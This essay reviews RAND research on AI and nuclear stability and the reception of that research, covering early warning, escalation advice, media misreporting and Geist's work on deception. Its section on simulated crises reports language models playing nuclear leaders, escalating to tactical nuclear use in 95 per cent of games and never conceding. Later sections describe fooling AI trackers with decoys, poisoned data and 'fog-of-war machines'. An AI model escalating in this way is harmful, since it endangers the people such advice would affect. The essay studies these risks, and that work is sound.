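The chance that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 100,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, only about 9 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, about 99 per cent are real. Leaders would therefore need a good estimate of how likely an attack was, but there are no data from which to calculate one. A program like VRYAN would raise their estimate.

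Geist and Lohn also hope that better intelligence could make surprise attacks harder to prepare and allies easier to assure, so that the United States could keep fewer weapons and alarm its rivals less. This would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, benign intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems, which would be hard to achieve. Even reliable predictions could do harm, because an aggressor who felt able to foresee the other side's response might take more risks.

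The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI gains a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. If this period falls in peacetime, developers may have time to make the system more reliable and users may learn its limits. Eventually the system might make fewer mistakes than people. Horowitz adds that people can go from trusting a system too much to trusting it too little, which is also dangerous if officers ignore a system that could have exposed a false warning.

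This optimism is more justified for early warning than for advice on escalation. Warning systems run every day, and operators can learn from each false alarm. Advice on escalation gets a real test only in a crisis, and even then nobody finds out what would have happened if the leaders had ignored it. Developers also keep replacing their models, so the risky early period could begin again with each new one.

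Geist and Lohn discuss giving the adversary a copy of the algorithm, an idea they call highly optimistic. If both sides knew how the adviser would react, they argue, miscalculation might become nearly impossible. They also raise two objections. The adversary could provoke the state up to the point at which the AI would recommend escalation, and it could study its copy for ways to fool the AI. They answer with a principle from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy will get hold of the system. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser is safe to use only if it would remain safe when the adversary has a copy.

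That is a good standard for testing the system, but a weaker argument for sharing a copy with an adversary. The adversary would have to believe that the copy matched the system in use, and it would not see the secret intelligence that went into the original. It also could not learn from the copy whether the leaders would follow the advice.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now test how AI behaves in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

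On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

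Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and two more happened when accidents escalated less severe moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games. The games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a model that seems restrained in an exercise without a deadline may give very different advice to a president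 who has ten minutes to decide, even if no enemy has interfered with it.

The frequent use of nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would usually have brought a model closer to losing. The models also played leaders rather than advisers, so no human could reject their choices. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

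Payne cites other experiments with similar results. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in an imagined US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. This result is more telling than Payne's totals because it compares models with people. Together, the experiments are a good reason to distrust current models as crisis advisers, but they can't show how a leader would use the advice.

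### Which states would take the risk, and what they have promised

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz returns to the argument he and his co-authors made in 2019, that states accept riskier automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. States confident of that ability have less reason to take the risk, since they can wait to check a warning and still retaliate if it proves true. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers might be too.

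Horowitz presents this as theory and says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. If he is right, Geist and Lohn's two cases make each other worse, because a state that thinks AI can find its missiles will be more willing to rely on risky AI of its own. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China was investing heavily in AI decision support partly for that reason. But the theory fits automated warning and launch better than advice, because an AI adviser can seem harmless even to a very secure state when a human still makes the decision.

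Official promises of human control have the same gap. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. A president who launched missiles because an AI recommended it would still be keeping that agreement. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. That promise covers advice, but it requires only that a person be involved, as the Patriot crews were.

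Trump and Xi reached the latest understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His account covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it does not mention advice from AI or say what human involvement would require. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents had agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, which they could use to discuss such details (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

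Horowitz proposes an agreement to keep a human in every decision to launch nuclear weapons, even if a state uses AI for early warning. This would rule out a fully automatic launch, but a leader could still order a launch on bad advice.

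## How the report was received, and Geist's later view

RAND released the paper on 24 April 2018, and news sites covered it straight away, though some of their accounts contradicted each other. Gizmodo reported a "grim conclusion" that AI had "significant potential" to undermine nuclear security. A day after the release, IFLScience reported in *AI Could Force Us Into Nuclear War By 2040* (2018) that most experts thought AI would not be advanced enough by 2040 to have much impact on nuclear security.

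Gizmodo's story was closer to the paper than IFLScience's. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI had significant potential to upset nuclear stability, though their claim that the participants agreed on this is hard to assess. The word "grim" was Gizmodo's, but its story also quoted Geist and Lohn's hope that AI might reduce distrust between nuclear powers. IFLScience's claim about "most experts" has no basis in the paper, because Geist and Lohn never counted the sceptics. The claim probably came from RAND's publicity.

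### RAND's feature article

RAND wrote a feature about the paper for general readers, which appeared on the World Economic Forum's site as *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018). It alternates between Stanislav Petrov's night in the Soviet warning bunker and the argument about deterrence, and it ends with three "perspectives" from the workshops. In the first, many AI experts doubt that AI will be ready by 2040 to play a significant role in nuclear decisions. In the second, the nuclear strategists reply that an adversary only has to think the AI works.

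IFLScience quoted this feature, calling it a blog post. It seems to have changed "many of the AI experts" to "most experts", and "nuclear decisions" to nuclear security in general. It also ended with the sceptics' view, which therefore reads like its conclusion, although it had explained earlier that even an imperfect AI could frighten an opponent.

The feature made this mistake easy to make. It set sceptical AI experts against worried strategists, whereas Geist and Lohn wrote that people disagreed even within each profession. It also said the sceptics doubted AI because an enemy could hack it or poison its training data, which in the paper is the Subversionists' argument. In the paper, that argument can point to a higher risk of war as well as a lower one, but a reader of the feature would see those weaknesses mainly as a reason not to worry.

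RAND's feature also used "superintelligence" for the kind of AI that had beaten a Go champion, though Geist and Lohn meant something far more capable by the word.

### Mutual assured destruction and "doomsday AI"

Several outlets reported a much stronger claim than the paper made. Army Technology wrote that, according to Geist and Lohn, AI "fundamentally removes" mutual assured destruction. Electronics360 wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Could Convince Humans to Press the Big Red Button* (2018) that AI could eliminate mutual assured destruction. Browne wrote in a CNBC story, *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, that AI could stop nuclear weapons from being a deterrent.

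Geist and Lohn thought AI could undermine mutual assured destruction only "in an extreme case". They worried mainly about doubt over retaliation, which could arise in much less extreme cases. The objection that Russian submarines would survive an American attack is a good answer to Army Technology's version of the argument but a poor one to Geist and Lohn's, because a government with submarines at sea could still panic about its missiles on land, or doubt that an ally would risk its own cities to defend it.

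Other stories revived the idea of killer machines, which Geist and Lohn had dismissed. City AM's *AI could cause a nuclear war by 2040* reported a RAND warning that computers could end humanity by "mistake or malice", a phrase RAND's feature had used to describe a fear dating from the early Cold War. It also put "doomsday AI" in quotation marks, though the phrase does not appear in the paper. Fox News's *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* opened by asking about a "robot doomsday", then accurately quoted Geist saying that AI could make war more likely while humans were still nominally in control.

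Army Technology, City AM and Fox News all printed the same quotation from Lohn, which suggests that RAND had supplied it. The quotation closely follows a passage in the paper's conclusion that lists three dangers: states may use AI before it is mature, an enemy may subvert it, or adversaries may believe it is more capable than it is. The quotation leaves out the third danger, the most distinctive part of the argument. Gizmodo quoted the original passage with all three.

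The most faithful of these stories was *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), in the defence publication Defense One. It quoted the claim that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing" and mentioned the hope that arms control could help. But it too added a suggestion of its own at the end, that fake news and AI might together bring about World War III.

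Lohn and Geist published a short version of the report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 April. They stressed the number of nuclear rivals. In the 1970s, they wrote, four of the five declared nuclear powers aimed mainly at the fifth, the Soviet Union. With nine nuclear powers, the situation becomes "almost unmanageable", and governments may be tempted to let AI act as a strategist. Lohn and Geist thought reliable AI strategists were still far off, and noted that changing a vehicle's paint before someone photographs it can be enough to fool an AI.

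Geist and Lohn discussed tracking only later in the article. They wrote that nations may "question" whether their missiles and submarines are vulnerable, but they did not repeat the paper's blunt statement that the tracker need only seem to work. A reader of the article alone could easily have missed how much of their case depends on what nations believe.

### What scholars took from it

Horowitz and colleagues complained in 2019 that few people had studied how AI and autonomous systems would affect nuclear stability. In a footnote, they list three exceptions: Geist and Lohn's paper, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study of autonomous weapons, and a report by the group Technology for Global Security. They do not discuss Geist and Lohn's argument there.

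Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) draw more on the report's content in *Against racing to AGI*, which argues that no country would benefit from racing its rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task). They cite Geist and Lohn once for the danger of the "mere impression" that a rival can locate nuclear weapons, and once for the risk that an enemy could subvert AI involved in military decisions.

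The citations are apt, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum again go further than Geist and Lohn did by saying that such an impression might undermine mutual assured destruction. They also note that AI could make military decisions more reliable, but don't mention that Geist and Lohn made the same point. Their discussion of nuclear instability leaves out the RAND model of flight times and the proposal to keep certain weapons away from mobile launchers. Omitting the flight-time model is serious because the model shows that even perfect tracking may not be enough to destroy a moving launcher.

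### Geist's turn to deception

In October 2019, Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal responded to a call for ideas from the co-chairs of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In *Military Deception* (2019), they asked whether deceiving the enemy might be AI's "killer app". American planners had hoped for decades to see everything on the battlefield, but Geist and Blumenthal thought that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Geist already had a fellowship to write a book on AI and nuclear war, which became *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023).

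The book is about whether AI could make nuclear war winnable, the extreme case that Geist and Lohn had covered only briefly. Geist thinks nobody should count on it. Armed forces have previously expected to see everything and been disappointed. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and mobile missiles can still hide. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains that Geist blames such failures on basic limits from computer science rather than immature technology.

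One limit is that data may be false, because an enemy can plant disinformation and sensors can break. An analyst therefore needs a theory about which data to ignore, and cannot get one just by collecting more equally doubtful data.

A simple example, not Geist's, shows how serious this can be. Suppose a state surrounds each launcher with ten decoys that look identical to a satellite. Each object has a one in eleven chance of being the launcher, and a thousand more pictures from the same satellite would not change that. By Bayes' rule, a picture changes the odds only if a launcher is more or less likely than a decoy to produce it, and here both produce the same pictures. If each object required three warheads, as in one of the RAND model's results, firing at 50 launchers and all their decoys would take 1,650 warheads, more than the New START treaty allowed either side to deploy.

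The other limit applies even when the data are true. Many different situations on the ground can fit the same sensor readings. More data rule some of them out, but the time needed to work through the rest can grow faster than anyone can add computers. If a satellite photographs ten identical launchers on each of two passes, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the launchers in the first picture with those in the second. A third pass raises the number of possible histories to about 13 trillion. A computer can quickly find the best match for two passes without checking every possibility, but nobody knows a method for three or more that is fast in every case.

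Lin admires the argument but points out two gaps in it. Results like this concern the hardest cases, which a commander may never face. A program may also find a nearly optimal answer far faster than it could find the best one. In the example, knowing how fast a launcher can drive would immediately eliminate most of the 13 trillion histories.

These are fair points, but a state hiding its missiles will try to create the hardest cases it can, and a search that finds nearly all the launchers still leaves the state some to retaliate with. Even so, computational limits do not show how close to complete a search could get. An incomplete search could still frighten the other side or tempt a reckless leader, which is what worried Geist and Lohn in 2018.

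### Fog-of-war machines

Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes "fog-of-war machines", systems of deception that might combine faked images and intercepted messages, false radar signals, and physical objects designed to fool an AI that classifies images. Geist argues that states should worry less about building a WOPR, the computer that plans nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, than about sabotaging the enemy's view of the world. He calls this strategy "Anti-WOPR".

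Lin explains that the hiding side has another advantage. A state knows its own launchers far better than an enemy does and can test decoys against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which tricks it will face. Lin compares this with earlier contests, such as when radar exposed bombers and air forces responded by jamming it, dropping strips of reflective material and flying lower.

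Some evidence suggests that armies are already preparing for this. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the Chinese army teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's AI. It also trains its own people to notice when their machines are wrong. This fits Geist's prediction but does not show that the methods would protect nuclear missiles.

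Geist titles his book's conclusion "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism". If hiding nuclear forces remains easier than finding them, states keep their ability to retaliate and have less reason to strike early. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) uses the book as a cautious alternative to the warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival close to superintelligence could prompt a preventive strike.

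Geist's optimism has limits because he thinks AI could greatly change deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe. He expects states to deliberately create ambiguous situations in which an enemy's sensor readings support several reasonable interpretations. He also describes a form of deterrence that tries to change how an adversary interprets the world, as well as what it expects to gain or lose.

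This could easily go wrong in a crisis, because a state cannot be sure of confusing only the part of an enemy's intelligence service that looks for missiles. The enemy may also stop believing true signs that no attack is coming. In 2018, Geist and Lohn had hoped that better intelligence on all sides might calm rivals, and had discussed giving an adversary a copy of an AI adviser. Geist now expects states to seek safety by making their enemies' intelligence worse.

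### What changed after 2018

Geist built the book's case around arguments already in the paper. The Subversionists had said that states could protect their launchers by fooling AI. Geist and Lohn had acknowledged limited data and "information-theoretic arguments" as reasons a tracker might fail, but did not develop the point. In 2018 they had also quoted the strategist Paul Bracken to support their concern about AI and deterrence. In the book, Geist cites Bracken's later claim that AI is finally bringing near-total awareness of the battlefield as an example of the view he disputes.

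The biggest change is that the book treats uncertainty as a reason for an attacker to doubt that a first strike would work, while the paper treated it as a reason for a state to fear for its missiles. Uncertainty can have both effects at once, and which matters more depends on whether leaders trust their own decoys. Lin's point about testing gives them some reason to, but they can test the decoys only against their best guess at the enemy's sensors.

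Lin calls the book "required reading for every strategic analyst". Karadeniz also praises it, but criticises its limited treatment of non-Western perspectives and of regions such as South Asia and the Middle East, and its lack of specific recommendations on arms control or crisis management. The regional gap matters because good deception takes money, skill and room to hide. Russia and China have plenty of all three, but North Korea has fewer resources and a much smaller road network, so Geist's optimism may apply least to one of the states with the most reason to fear a first strike.
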